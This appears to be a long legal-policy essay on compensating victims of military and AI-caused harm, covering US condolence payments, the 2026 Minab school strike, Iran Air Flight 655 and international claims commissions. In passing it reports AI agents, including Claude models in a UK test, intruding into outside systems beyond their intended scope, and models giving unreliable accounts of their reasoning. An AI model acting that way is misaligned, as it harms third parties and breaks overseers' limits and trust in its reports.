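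In Kabul on August 29, 2021, a US drone crew fired a missile at a Toyota and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Surveillance teams expecting an Islamic State attack had followed the car for about eight hours and mistaken the driver's errands for preparations. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the suspected explosives in his car were probably water containers. Senior officers defended the strike at first, but the Pentagon took responsibility in less than a month (Associated Press, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, 2026). It then offered the family condolence payments, without announcing an amount, and help moving to the United States. An Air Force inquiry blamed confirmation bias, among other errors, but found no violation of the law of war, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody.

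Such offers had become rare by then. The Pentagon reported no payments for 2020, the first year of the $3 million authority. According to a later Just Security article, the military went another year without paying anyone, despite recent reforms.

### Arguments for and against condolence payments

The best argument for these payments is that they can reach people who have no legal claim to compensation. In Articles of War's *Beyond Compliance Symposium* (2024), the law professor Luke Moffett imagines two 11-year-old boys walking along a road. An army jeep swerves to avoid a suspected bomb and kills one of them, then sets off a second device that kills the other. Neither family could claim reparations if the law required a serious violation, because the driver committed none. Moffett would base payment on the harm, which is the same for both families regardless of how the law classifies it.

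Payments can also come quickly. By October 11, eight days after the strike, the Pentagon had said it would compensate the Kunduz families, months before it finished its investigation.

When armed forces can choose whom to pay, they can also pay some victims far more than others. In January 2015 an American drone strike in Pakistan accidentally killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian aid worker Giovanni Lo Porto. President Obama apologised publicly, and the US government compensated both families. Lo Porto's family reportedly received about €1.2 million, several hundred times the average payment for an Afghan death. In *Designing Amends for Lawful Civilian Casualties*, Wexler and Robbennolt contrast this with the treatment of local civilians in Pakistan and Yemen. Their families received no direct information, apology or money from the United States, although some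 payments may have passed through their own governments.

Wexler and Robbennolt also doubt that money is enough, and think families need an explanation and some assurance about the future. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the United States usually paid without acknowledging that it had caused the death or promising to prevent another. The Netherlands faced this objection when it agreed to spend €4.4 million on community projects in Hawija, an Iraqi town where its air force had killed dozens of civilians by bombing an Islamic State bomb factory in 2015. Victims rejected the plan because they wanted an apology and individual compensation.

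A more serious charge is that armies pay to avoid scrutiny. The clearest evidence comes from Northern Ireland, where Moffett and Kevin Hearty studied compensation for deaths in the first decade of the Troubles. The payments were court awards and settlements under a statutory scheme, so this was not quite a condolence programme. Moffett and Hearty found that the British defence ministry settled cases partly to keep soldiers from giving evidence in public. Families who settled privately accepted a half or a third of what a court would have awarded. Later inquiries and inquests found that soldiers had used lethal force unlawfully in several cases.

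Brigadier General Rich Gross, whom Gregory interviewed, strongly rejected the idea that the United States paid people off to avoid investigating war crimes. Moffett would require staff who find credible evidence of a violation while assessing a payment to refer it for investigation, as the Pentagon's 2022 plan on civilian harm provides. That would keep payments from replacing investigations, provided the military assesses the case at all.

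### Whether payments in Iraq reduced violence

Gregory argues that the United States used condolence payments as a weapon. General David Petraeus, who commanded US forces in Iraq and later in Afghanistan, called money "my most important ammunition in this war". The 2020 policy has the same purpose, since its stated aim is to build friendly relations with local people and win their support.

In *Too Late to Apologize?* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Silverman tested whether condolence payments reduce insurgent violence. He compared changes in American condolence spending with changes in insurgent attacks across Iraqi districts from 2004 to 2008. Higher spending was followed by less violence. A likely explanation is that families who receive some acknowledgement are less inclined to help insurgents and more willing to inform on them.

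This is good but not conclusive evidence that the payments helped the forces making them. Commanders chose where to pay, and officers can reach bereaved families more easily in a district that is already becoming safer. Statistical controls reduce that problem but cannot remove it. The study also measured attacks, which are a poor measure of whether families felt fairly treated. The result gives commanders a reason to pay only where they need local support. An air force that bombs a distant country and has no troops there has much less to gain from paying.

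### The US civilian-harm programme in 2026

The Pentagon expanded its organisation for dealing with civilian harm after 2022. ProPublica reported that about 200 people did this work, including roughly 30 at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had required. They mapped where civilians were before attacks and assessed reports of harm afterwards.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut that office by about 90% shortly after becoming secretary in 2025, according to NPR (2026). Wes Bryant, who worked there, told the Associated Press that the cuts ended its work updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other sites that the military must not strike. When the war with Iran began, Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had one person assigned to reducing civilian casualties, according to Schwartz in *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*.

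The military still publishes an annual casualty report. According to Zahn's *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (2026), the military admitted in the latest report to its biggest incidents of civilian harm in years but did not account for dozens of people harmed in 2025. A fund for condolence payments is of little use when so few staff remain to identify the people the military has harmed.

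### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood in the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base and had once been part of the base. Teachers had just called parents to collect their children because bombs were falling on Tehran.

Sources disagree about how many people died. Airwars identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, and put the total at 157 to 168 deaths, with 95 to 111 people injured. The Associated Press gives the Iranian state media's toll as 168 deaths in total, but KEYT reports it as 168 children and 14 adults. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

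The strike reportedly resulted from outdated information. A US official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that the people developing targets did not know. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that the Pentagon's targeting software had repeatedly displayed warnings to re-check outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency".

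AI's role is less clear. Bloomberg reported that Maven, the military's AI-enabled targeting system, had recommended the school site as a target. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts (summarised in Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

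Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. Petraeus, now retired, also believes that a human made the final decision. If the reports are right, the system repeated a mistake already in the military's records, and people approved the result without checking it. Human supervision would then have failed as much as the AI did, but outsiders cannot confirm this without the Pentagon's findings.

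The Pentagon has not released the findings of its investigation into the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Investigators submitted them to Central Command in April, and members of Congress demanded their publication in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). President Trump had said in June, "I don't think it was us." In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would not be released until after the November 3 elections at the earliest (Crust News, 2026, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*). It was still unpublished on November 26 (Newsweek, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

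*U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, but that the military has not officially acknowledged responsibility. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, had confirmed that their models were the intruders.

No American offer of payment to the Minab families has become public. At the Kunduz rates, paying for 157 to 168 deaths and every reported injury would cost $1.2 million to $1.4 million, less than half of what section 1213 allows in a year. The rules are a bigger obstacle than the cost, because a commander could conclude that Iran's population is at war with the United States, or that families with ties to the Revolutionary Guard are not "friendly". A payment would also be hard to reconcile with the president's denial, even if the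 accompanying letter admitted nothing.

China promised the pupils' parents $200,000 in March, according to Jago News' *China to donate $200,000 to families of Iran school strike victims* (2026). That is about $1,600 for each of the 123 children Airwars identified. Iran has demanded reparations from the United States. The United States has previously paid compensation, without admitting liability, for Iranian civilians killed when one of its warships shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988.

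## The payment for Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was using Aegis, an automated combat system that links radar and computers to anti-aircraft missiles. The United States offered the families money within days but never accepted that it owed them any. Most of the families waited more than seven years to be paid.

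### What the radar showed and what the crew believed

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The flight lasted about seven minutes, and the ship's Aegis system correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed along a commercial air corridor.

The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes two main errors. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radar signal with a code. One operator saw a military code and identified the airliner as an F-14 fighter. His equipment was probably still aimed at the airport, so the code may have come from a military plane on the ground. The airliner remained labeled an F-14 even though the code never reappeared.

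Less than a minute before Captain Will Rogers fired, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, though his own display would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed the report on without checking his own display. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats. He had been aware of the aircraft for about four minutes, and it had not answered the ship's radio warnings. He fired when it was about nine miles away and flying at more than 13,000 feet.

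Medical experts suggested that "scenario fulfillment" could explain the false report. People convinced that an attack is under way may reject information that doesn't fit.

General George Crist, the head of Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, both reviewed the investigation. Crist thought this report might have been pivotal, but Crowe doubted that it had been decisive. Crowe also thought the F-14 label had made little difference, because without it the ship would have kept treating the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile". Standing instructions required crews to label every aircraft coming from Iran as an assumed enemy, and Crist ordered the instructions corrected. The crew had therefore started from a false presumption in their superiors' written instructions, much as Anthropic's models started from a false statement that they had no internet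 access.

Crowe concluded that Aegis had "performed as designed" and that people still had to identify the type of aircraft. But he also recommended that the large screens in front of the captain show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. They showed its course and speed, while its altitude appeared on a separate readout. A system can work as designed and still contribute to a mistake if its design makes an important fact easy to miss. The Navy also had an interest in clearing Aegis. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that Navy leaders had feared for weeks that the disaster would discredit the system.

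The investigation found no negligence or culpable conduct by US naval personnel. Crist had given one officer an administrative censure, but the Department of Defense withdrew it on Crowe's advice. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible because it had let an airliner fly into a gun battle.

Crowe at first said that the plane was diving and outside its normal corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Investigators were able to correct the public record because Aegis had recorded its own data.

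### An offer made before the facts were in

President Reagan announced on July 11 that the United States would pay the families, before the Navy's investigators reported on July 28. In the State Department's *Background Briefing on Iranian Airbus Compensation to Victims* (1988), an official set out three principles of international law. A state owes nothing for incidental damage from a lawful use of force, must pay if the force was unlawful or grossly negligent, and may pay ex gratia whether or not it is liable.

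The official said the investigation would not affect the size of the payments. This let the government make an offer quickly, but it also meant denying fault before knowing what had happened. Under the official's second principle, a finding of gross negligence would have created a duty to pay.

The United States offered to pay the victims' families, not the Iranian government, and required recipients to sign a release. It would decide the amount itself, and it offered nothing for the aircraft because the Iranian state owned Iran Air. Past cases varied too widely to offer much guidance. According to the Los Angeles Times (1988), Israel had paid $30,000 per victim for a Libyan airliner it shot down in 1973, while claims over an Iraqi attack on the American frigate Stark in 1987 reportedly reached $1 million per victim.

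Some Americans opposed the offer. Two Tennessee counties had heard that each family might receive $200,000, and they wanted the government to spend the money on American citizens instead. Their resolutions are among the letters filed with the State Department briefing in the Reagan Library.

### The debate over paying while denying liability

The American Journal of International Law published several views on the offer in April 1989. Leich's *Denial of Liability* (1989) set out the government's case that the shooting was lawful self-defence, because the captain had tried repeatedly to contact an unidentified aircraft and believed it might attack within minutes. The United States therefore regarded any payment as humanitarian. A letter in the journal's *Correspondence* section quoted Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, as saying that the basis for payment was "essentially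 within the discretion of the state offering such payments".

Maier (1989), in *Ex Gratia Payments and the Iranian Airline Tragedy*, also discussed whether the United States should pay ex gratia, but noted an inconsistency. When Israel and Iraq paid for attacks on American ships, the United States claimed they were legally obliged to pay, which both countries disputed. The official at the 1988 briefing had likewise declined to call Iraq's payments for the Stark ex gratia. The official argued that the cases differed because the Iraqi pilot had taken his time, whereas Rogers had only seconds to decide.

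That distinction matters if liability depends on fault, but not under the rule in *Ranson v. Kitner*, where an honest mistake was no excuse. *The Bill Comes Due on Iran Air 655*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, argued that the United States should accept liability even though it had no obligation to.

Because the payment was voluntary, the families could not insist on it. The U.S. government's refusal to pay through Iran's government was part of the reason the Iranian families received nothing for years.

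### Why the payment needed a lawsuit

The United States asked Iran for details of the victims through Switzerland, because the two countries had no diplomatic relations, but it received no list. In February 1989, an Iranian insurance company sent a letter claiming all the damages, for both the people and the aircraft. On May 17, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states.

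The suit helped give the American government the legal authority it needed to spend the money. The Justice Department's *Availability of the Judgment Fund for Settlements with Foreign Countries* (1989) explained that the usual laws did not apply because the State Department's claims statute covered only that department's own activities and the military's claims statutes excluded combat.

The remaining option was the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation that pays court judgments against the United States and settlements of actual or imminent lawsuits. The opinion, signed by William Barr, concluded that the ICJ counted as a "foreign court or tribunal" under the relevant law, so the government could use the fund to settle Iran's case. It could also settle with the other five countries whose citizens had died, on the assumption that they would soon sue. The government still described the payments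 as voluntary, but its authority to use the fund depended on an actual or imminent lawsuit.

The opinion also advised the government to consider getting releases from the families as well as their governments, since relatives might sue in American courts. Some relatives did sue the government, along with companies that had helped to build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court ruled against them, holding that the government was immune from suits over combat and that the policy behind that immunity also protected the contractors.

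### The 1989 offer and the case in The Hague

In July 1989 the United States offered $250,000 for each wage-earning victim and $100,000 for each of the others, regardless of nationality. But it would pay for Iranian victims only if Iran accepted an "appropriate intermediary" to distribute the money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Offers Up to $250,000 for Each Death on Iran Jet* (1989).

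According to the American pleading of March 1991, printed in the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (2000), the United States had identified 79 eligible relatives of non-Iranian victims and had paid 32 of them a total of $1,838,998. That averages about $57,000 per relative, with relatives of the same victim sharing one payment. The rest were waiting for payment or had chosen to sue. No Iranian family had received anything, and the United States said that Iran had forbidden its citizens to accept payment.

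The pleading asked the court to dismiss the case without considering whether the shooting was lawful. Iran relied on three treaties, and the United States argued that none of them gave the court jurisdiction:

- The Chicago Convention on civil aviation allows appeals against certain decisions of the UN's aviation agency. The United States argued that the agency's resolution on Flight 655 was not one of them.
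- The Montreal Convention on attacks against aircraft requires states to try negotiation and arbitration first, which Iran had not done. The United States also argued that it covers crimes by individuals, not acts of armed forces.
- Iran had first invoked the 1955 Treaty of Amity between the two countries 14 months after filing its case. The United States called the treaty irrelevant and said that Iran had not tried diplomacy first.

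Iran replied that it was the United States that had refused to negotiate. The court never ruled on any of this. According to the International Court of Justice's overview of the case, *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*, the two governments asked the court in August 1994 to postpone the hearings because they had begun negotiating.

The lawsuit added to the public record. Leich's article had placed the fight with the gunboats in international waters, but the United States acknowledged in its pleading that the Vincennes had moved into waters claimed by Iran during the fight. It justified this as self-defence.

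### What the 1996 settlement says

The two governments signed the settlement on February 9, 1996. In the International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the United States recognises the incident as a "terrible human tragedy" and expresses "deep regret over the loss of lives". The published text does not say that firing was wrong or that the crew made a mistake, and it neither admits nor denies liability. Reagan had already expressed regret in 1988, so Iran gained little from having it repeated in the agreement.

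The agreement provides $61.8 million for the heirs of 248 Iranian victims, an average of about $249,000 per victim. In return, Iran gave up all claims connected with the case and promised to cover the United States against any further claim by Iran or its agencies. Each side agreed to bear its own legal costs and not to treat the settlement as a precedent. The published text contains no release of claims by the families. However, one of the agreement's two unpublished annexes sets conditions for distributing the money and may have required such a release.

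Briscoe reported in *U.S. Settles In Downing Of Iranian Jet* that the rates were $300,000 for a wage earner and $150,000 for anyone else. Those rates add up to exactly $61.8 million if 164 of the victims were wage earners and 84 were not. The same numbers can be used to calculate the value of the 1989 offer.

| | July 1989 offer | February 1996 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Each wage earner | $250,000 | $300,000 |
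| Each other victim | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Total for 248 Iranian victims | $49.4 million | $61.8 million |

The total rose by 25%, but American consumer prices rose by about the same amount over those years. After inflation, the Iranian families as a group received about what the United States had offered them in 1989, without interest. Families of wage earners received slightly less than they had been offered, and the others received more.

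The payments were still about 40 times the $6,000 that the United States later paid for each death at Kunduz. The publicity and the comparison with other air disasters probably did more to raise them than Iran's lawsuit did, since the Tennessee counties had heard of a $200,000 figure nine months before Iran sued.

### A package that each side could describe differently

The $61.8 million was part of a larger payment of $131.8 million. The other $70 million settled Iranian claims before the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal over frozen bank assets and similar matters, according to the tribunal's *Partial Award on Agreed Terms* (1996). The two governments arranged to complete seven steps at a single meeting, including the payments and the withdrawal of the ICJ case. If any step failed, the whole settlement would lapse.

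The families' money went to a Swiss bank, and the State Department said none of it would go to Iran's government. Wolters Kluwer's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* points out that this arrangement was unusual, because only states can be parties to a case at the ICJ and they normally claim on their citizens' behalf.

Iran's state news agency reported that $30 million of the payment was for the aircraft, which American officials denied. The tribunal's Iranian members added a note to the award describing "the greater part" of the payment as settling the ICJ case. By the published figures, the ICJ settlement was only 47% of the payment, but another $30 million for the aircraft would have brought it to about 70%. The note may just be loosely worded, but combining the claims made it easier for each government to explain the payment differently to its own public.

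### Where the likeness to AI agents fails

The most important difference from a case involving an AI agent is that a naval officer decided to fire. Everyone agreed that the United States was responsible for what its captain did, and disputed only whether he had acted lawfully. When an AI agent causes harm, the parties may also dispute whose act it was.

The Vincennes's Aegis system had the correct altitude and people misreported it, whereas the Claude models drew the false conclusions themselves. Requiring a human to approve each action would have prevented some of the 2026 intrusions, but the Vincennes already had that safeguard.

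Investigators also have better ways to find the cause of an AI agent's mistake. Crowe and Crist could only give opinions on whether the captain would have fired without the false report of a descent. A developer can test that kind of question by re-running the model, as Anthropic did. Victims who settle with a developer could ask for those results as well as money.

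## Claims between states and claims commissions

The Iranian families of Flight 655 received their money because one government made a claim against another. States have dealt with private losses this way since at least 1794, when Britain and the United States agreed to set up joint commissions for their citizens' claims. The method can compensate thousands of people at once, but only if one state is willing to bring the claim and another is willing, or forced, to pay it.

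### From a private loss to a payment between governments

An injured person usually cannot bring a claim against a foreign state under international law. The person's own government can take up the claim, which lawyers call espousal. International law then treats the injury as the government's own, so the government controls the claim. The government can refuse to bring the claim, settle it for less than the loss, or trade it for something unrelated.

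A state can normally bring a claim for a victim only if the victim is its citizen and has first tried the courts of the state that supposedly caused the harm. In 2006 the International Law Commission (ILC), a UN body of legal experts that drafts rules for states, proposed waiving the requirement to try those courts first for victims who had no relevant connection with that state. The waiver would help someone harmed at home by a foreign AI agent, who never chose to deal with the country the agent came from.

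The two governments then negotiate. They may agree on a claims commission, which decides many claims arising from one event or conflict, or on a lump-sum settlement, in which one state pays a single sum for many victims and the other divides it among them.

Iran paid the United States a lump sum of $105 million in 1990, according to the US Department of Justice's *Completed Programs*. The money covered American citizens' claims of under $250,000 each and loans the US government had made to Iran before the revolution. The State Department allotted $50 million to the citizens and $55 million to the loans. An American commission then reviewed 3,066 claims. It upheld 1,066, denied 1,422 and dismissed 578, either at the claimants' request or because it could not find the claimants, according to the US Department of Justice's *Final Report on the Iran Claims Program* (2014).

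The commission awarded $41.6 million for losses and $45 million in interest. By then investment had raised the fund to $57.8 million, which was still not enough to pay both. Successful claimants received the full value of their losses but only 35% of the interest, which together came to about two-thirds of their total awards. The governments had fixed the sum before anyone valued the claims, so the claimants bore the risk that it would be too small.

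A settlement between states also ends the private claims it covers, and a government can give these up without getting anything for the people who held them. The 1981 agreements that freed 52 American hostages in Tehran ruled out claims over their capture and detention, according to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's account of its jurisdiction. American courts later dismissed hostages' suits against Iran, and Congress did not create a fund that could compensate them until 2015.

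### Why a lump sum needs no finding of fault

A state pays a lump sum to end a dispute with another state. The paying state avoids a judgment and further claims, and the receiving state avoids the risk of losing. They have to agree on the amount but not on who was right, and the settlement agreement can describe the payment as ex gratia. The commission that divides the money may have to examine the paying state's conduct to decide which claims are valid, but its rulings do not bind that state.

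Settling can still look like an admission of weakness. In 2016 the United States paid Iran $400 million in cash to settle part of an old claim, at almost the same time that Iran released five Americans from prison. Republicans accused the Obama administration of paying a ransom, according to Mondaq, a site that republishes lawyers' commentary.

### Three institutions for large numbers of claims

The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal has sat in The Hague since 1981 and works much like a court. Claimants have to prove their case against an opponent who contests it. Iran and the United States each appoint three of the nine arbitrators, and those six choose the other three. Nearly all of the roughly 4,700 private American claims are now closed, and they produced more than $2.5 billion in awards, according to the US Department of State's *Iran-U.S. Claims Tribunal*. Some of the Iranian assets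 that the United States had frozen went into a security account, which Iran had to top up whenever it fell below $500 million, so claimants did not have to rely on Iran's willingness to pay.

The cases between the two governments have moved much more slowly. The tribunal heard the largest of them in 2019 and had not ruled on it by February 2026, Mondaq reported. Wolters Kluwer estimated in 2016 that the tribunal had about 70 years of work left, based on one judge's figure of five years per case.

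The United Nations Compensation Commission could not have examined claims so thoroughly, because it received about 2.7 million of them after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. The Security Council had declared Iraq liable for all direct losses from the invasion, and Iraq had accepted this, so the commission did not need to decide who was to blame. It only had to decide whether each loss was real and resulted directly from the invasion, and how much it was worth.

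The final report of the United Nations Compensation Commission, sent to the Security Council with the *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council* (Gaffey, 2022), describes six categories of claim. People who had fled Iraq or Kuwait received a fixed $2,500, or $5,000 for a family, and needed only simple documents showing that they had left. Those who were seriously injured or had lost a close relative received $2,500 per injury or death, up to $10,000 for a family, and could claim more in another category if their loss was greater. For individual losses of up to $100,000, the commission used statistical sampling, in which staff examined some claims from a group of similar ones and applied the results to the rest. Larger claims required fuller evidence and individual review.

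The fixed payments were low. Successful claims for injury and death averaged $3,414, almost the same as the $3,426 that US forces paid on average for a death in Afghanistan two decades later. But the commission paid these claims before the much larger sums owed to companies and governments. It had paid all of them by the end of 1996, and it made its last payment to any claimant in January 2022. Companies, governments and international organisations received 78% of the money, and nobody received interest.

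This rough method seems to have caused few errors. An investigation found duplicate or excessive awards in about 30,000 claims, worth $82.9 million, or 0.7% of everything awarded to individuals. The investigation probably missed some well-disguised false claims. Administration cost $426 million over three decades, less than 1% of the awards. Fixed sums would also suit cases where an AI agent did similar damage to thousands of companies, provided someone had already accepted liability.

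Ukraine's compensation system has three parts, but only the first is working. The Register of Damage collects claims and evidence and checks them against its criteria. A claims commission is supposed to decide what each claimant should receive, and a compensation fund to pay it. By the end of September 2026, the register had received 195,000 claims and accepted more than 65,000, according to UNN's *Міжнародний Реєстр збитків відкрив для подання всі 43 категорії заяв* (2026). *Ukrainians counting the cost of war* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that the number received had reached 210,000 by November 21. LB.ua's *Уже подано 200 тисяч заяв а очікуються мільйони* (2026) reports that millions are expected.

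Ukraine's compensation commission needs 25 ratifications and enough money to start work. On October 1 it had ten ratifications, from nine countries and the European Union, according to ZMINA's *Agreement on Compensation Commission for Ukraine ratified by only 10* (2026). About ten more countries had told Ukraine they would ratify soon, which would still leave the commission about five short of 25. Ukraine's representative to the Council of Europe, Mykola Tochytskyi, warned that people would not trust the system until they saw a first payment.

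| | Iran-US tribunal | UN Compensation Commission | Ukraine register and commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | About 4,700 private American claims, plus cases between the governments | About 2.7 million | About 210,000 by November 2026 |
| Money | More than $2.5 billion awarded to Americans | $52.4 billion awarded, out of $352 billion claimed | None yet |
| Source of funds | Frozen Iranian assets, topped up by Iran | A share of Iraq's oil revenue, at first up to 30% and later as low as 0.5% | Undecided; supporters want to use frozen Russian assets |
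| Proof | Full proof in contested proceedings | Simple documents for the smallest claims, fuller evidence for large ones | The register checks eligibility; the commission will decide claims |
| Duration | Since 1981, with government cases still open in February 2026 | 1991 to 2022, with all claims decided by 2005 | Register created in 2023; commission not yet in operation |

Other states controlled the money in both systems that paid. The United States held Iran's assets, and the Security Council could take a share of Iraq's oil revenue. The council cannot do the same to Russia, which has a veto.

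### When a state answers for an AI agent

All three institutions deal with the conduct of states, whereas private companies run most AI agents. The rules of attribution, which determine who is legally treated as having committed an act, therefore matter more here. Under the ILC's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for the acts of its own organs, including its armed forces, and of bodies that exercise governmental powers. It is responsible for a private company's acts only in special cases, such as when it directed the act or later adopted it as its own. It is not responsible merely because it lets the company operate on its territory.

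These rules put the UK AI Security Institute in a different position from Anthropic or OpenAI. The institute is part of the British government, so its test in which Claude Mythos 5 affected outside organisations was an act of the United Kingdom. This holds even though the model went beyond the intended scope, because a state is also responsible for its organs when they exceed their instructions. If the test harmed anyone abroad, that person's government would still have to show that Britain had broken an international obligation. This could be difficult, because governments disagree about whether an intrusion that does no physical damage violates another state's sovereignty.

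When a private company caused the harm, the victim's state has to show that the company's home state failed to exercise due diligence, which means taking reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to other states from its territory. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held Albania responsible for mines in its waters that damaged British warships, without finding that Albania had laid them. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships.

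Due diligence resembles negligence, except that the defendant is a government instead of a company. A government could argue that it could hardly have stopped a hacking test it knew nothing about. That excuse became weaker after the disclosures of July 2026, but there is still no agreed standard for how closely a state must supervise AI testing. Governments also disagree about whether due diligence is a binding duty in cyberspace. A UN expert group said in 2015 that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations, but it presented this as a voluntary norm.

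### Trail Smelter and the 2006 principles

The best-known case of a state paying for a private company's pollution concerned a smelter at Trail in British Columbia. Its sulphur dioxide drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Farmers there had trouble suing, because Canadian courts would not hear claims about damage to foreign land and American courts lacked jurisdiction over the Canadian company. The United States took up their complaint, and in a 1935 convention Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage up to the start of 1932 and to let a tribunal decide on later damage. The tribunal awarded another $78,000 in 1938.

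In its final decision in 1941, the tribunal held that no state may allow the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It also set operating rules for the smelter and required compensation for any future damage even if the smelter obeyed the rules, which comes close to strict liability. But Canada had accepted responsibility in the convention before the tribunal began work, so the case is weaker authority against a state that has made no such agreement.

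Under the International Law Commission's 2006 principles on the allocation of loss, each state should ensure that foreign victims of hazardous activities on its territory receive prompt and adequate compensation, whether or not the state was at fault. The state should make the operator liable without proof of fault and require it to carry insurance or other financial security. If that does not cover the compensation, the state should ensure that more money is available. It should also give foreign victims access to its courts on the same terms as local victims.

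Applied to AI, the principles would make the company that ran the agent pay first. But they are not binding, and they cover only activities whose physical consequences create a risk of significant harm. An agent that shut down a foreign power station might qualify, but one that copied a database probably would not. Mauri (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, attributes the principles' limited influence to states' reluctance to pay for damage caused by private companies.

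### A private American agent in a foreign ministry

Suppose an AI agent run by an American company breaks into a foreign ministry's computers because it misidentifies them as part of an exercise. The ministry spends $2 million investigating the intrusion and replacing its credentials. The foreign state is itself the victim, so it does not need anyone to espouse its claim.

The intrusion would not count as an act of the United States unless American officials had directed it. The foreign government would therefore have to argue that the United States failed to supervise the company. The company's earlier incidents would help show that the danger was known, but the foreign government would also have to identify a step the United States should have taken, such as requiring developers to seal their test environments. It would then have to show that that step would have prevented the intrusion.

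Even a strong case might have no court to hear it. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states have consented, and the United States ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s. The claim would mainly be useful in negotiations. The United States might well make an ex gratia payment of $2 million to a close ally, but an adversary with the same loss would probably get nothing.

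The foreign government could instead sue the company in an American court, where it would have to prove negligence and might not recover purely financial losses. It could also deal with the company directly, and OpenAI has apologised to Australia. For an intrusion of this size, either option is more promising than a claim against the United States.

### A state's own autonomous weapon

When an army's weapon selects and attacks a target by itself, the attack is easy to attribute to the state, because a state is responsible for its armed forces. Showing a breach is harder. The ILC's 2001 articles do not make fault a general condition of state responsibility, but many rules on targeting contain a standard of care. Attackers must take "constant care" to spare civilians and do everything feasible to check what they are attacking. A state that takes these precautions and still hits the wrong target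 has not necessarily broken the law.

Mauri separates three kinds of error. A state is responsible if it deliberately uses a weapon where the weapon cannot tell soldiers from civilians. It is also responsible if it fails to test the weapon properly or overlooks a malfunction it should have known about. In the third kind, which Mauri calls a "false positive", the weapon attacks the wrong target although its users took every reasonable precaution. In that case nobody has breached an obligation, so the state owes the victims nothing.

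International bodies have already excused comparable human errors. In 2005, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission examined Ethiopian air attacks on six civilian sites and did not hold Ethiopia responsible, observing that aerial bombing always involves some regrettable mistakes. During NATO's 1999 campaign against Yugoslavia, a pilot attacking a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge twice hit a passenger train. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal saw no reason to open a criminal investigation.

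These decisions depended on what a person could reasonably have believed. A court cannot easily apply that test to a weapon, so Mauri argues that the system must be able to explain what it did in terms its operators can understand. Otherwise nobody could tell a false positive from a malfunction that the army should have prevented. But Anthropic's models gave unreliable accounts of their own reasoning, so re-running the system would be a better way to check, if the army allowed outsiders to do it.

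Because its invasion was unlawful, Iraq owed compensation for direct losses from the invasion, including those from individual attacks that broke no rule of targeting. Ukraine's register likewise covers damage from Russian aggression. In another chapter of *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, Dan Saxon describes Russian drones that use cameras and algorithms to identify military targets. A Ukrainian injured by one of them would probably not have to prove why the drone selected that target.

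### War torts and "killer pays"

In *War Torts* (2022), the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposes that states should have to compensate civilians for harm the states cause in any armed conflict, whether or not the attack was lawful. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim damages. War torts would exist alongside war crimes, much as a driver may face both a lawsuit and a prosecution. Crootof argues that better enforcement of the existing rules could not provide a remedy, because the lack of one is "built into the structure of the law of armed conflict".

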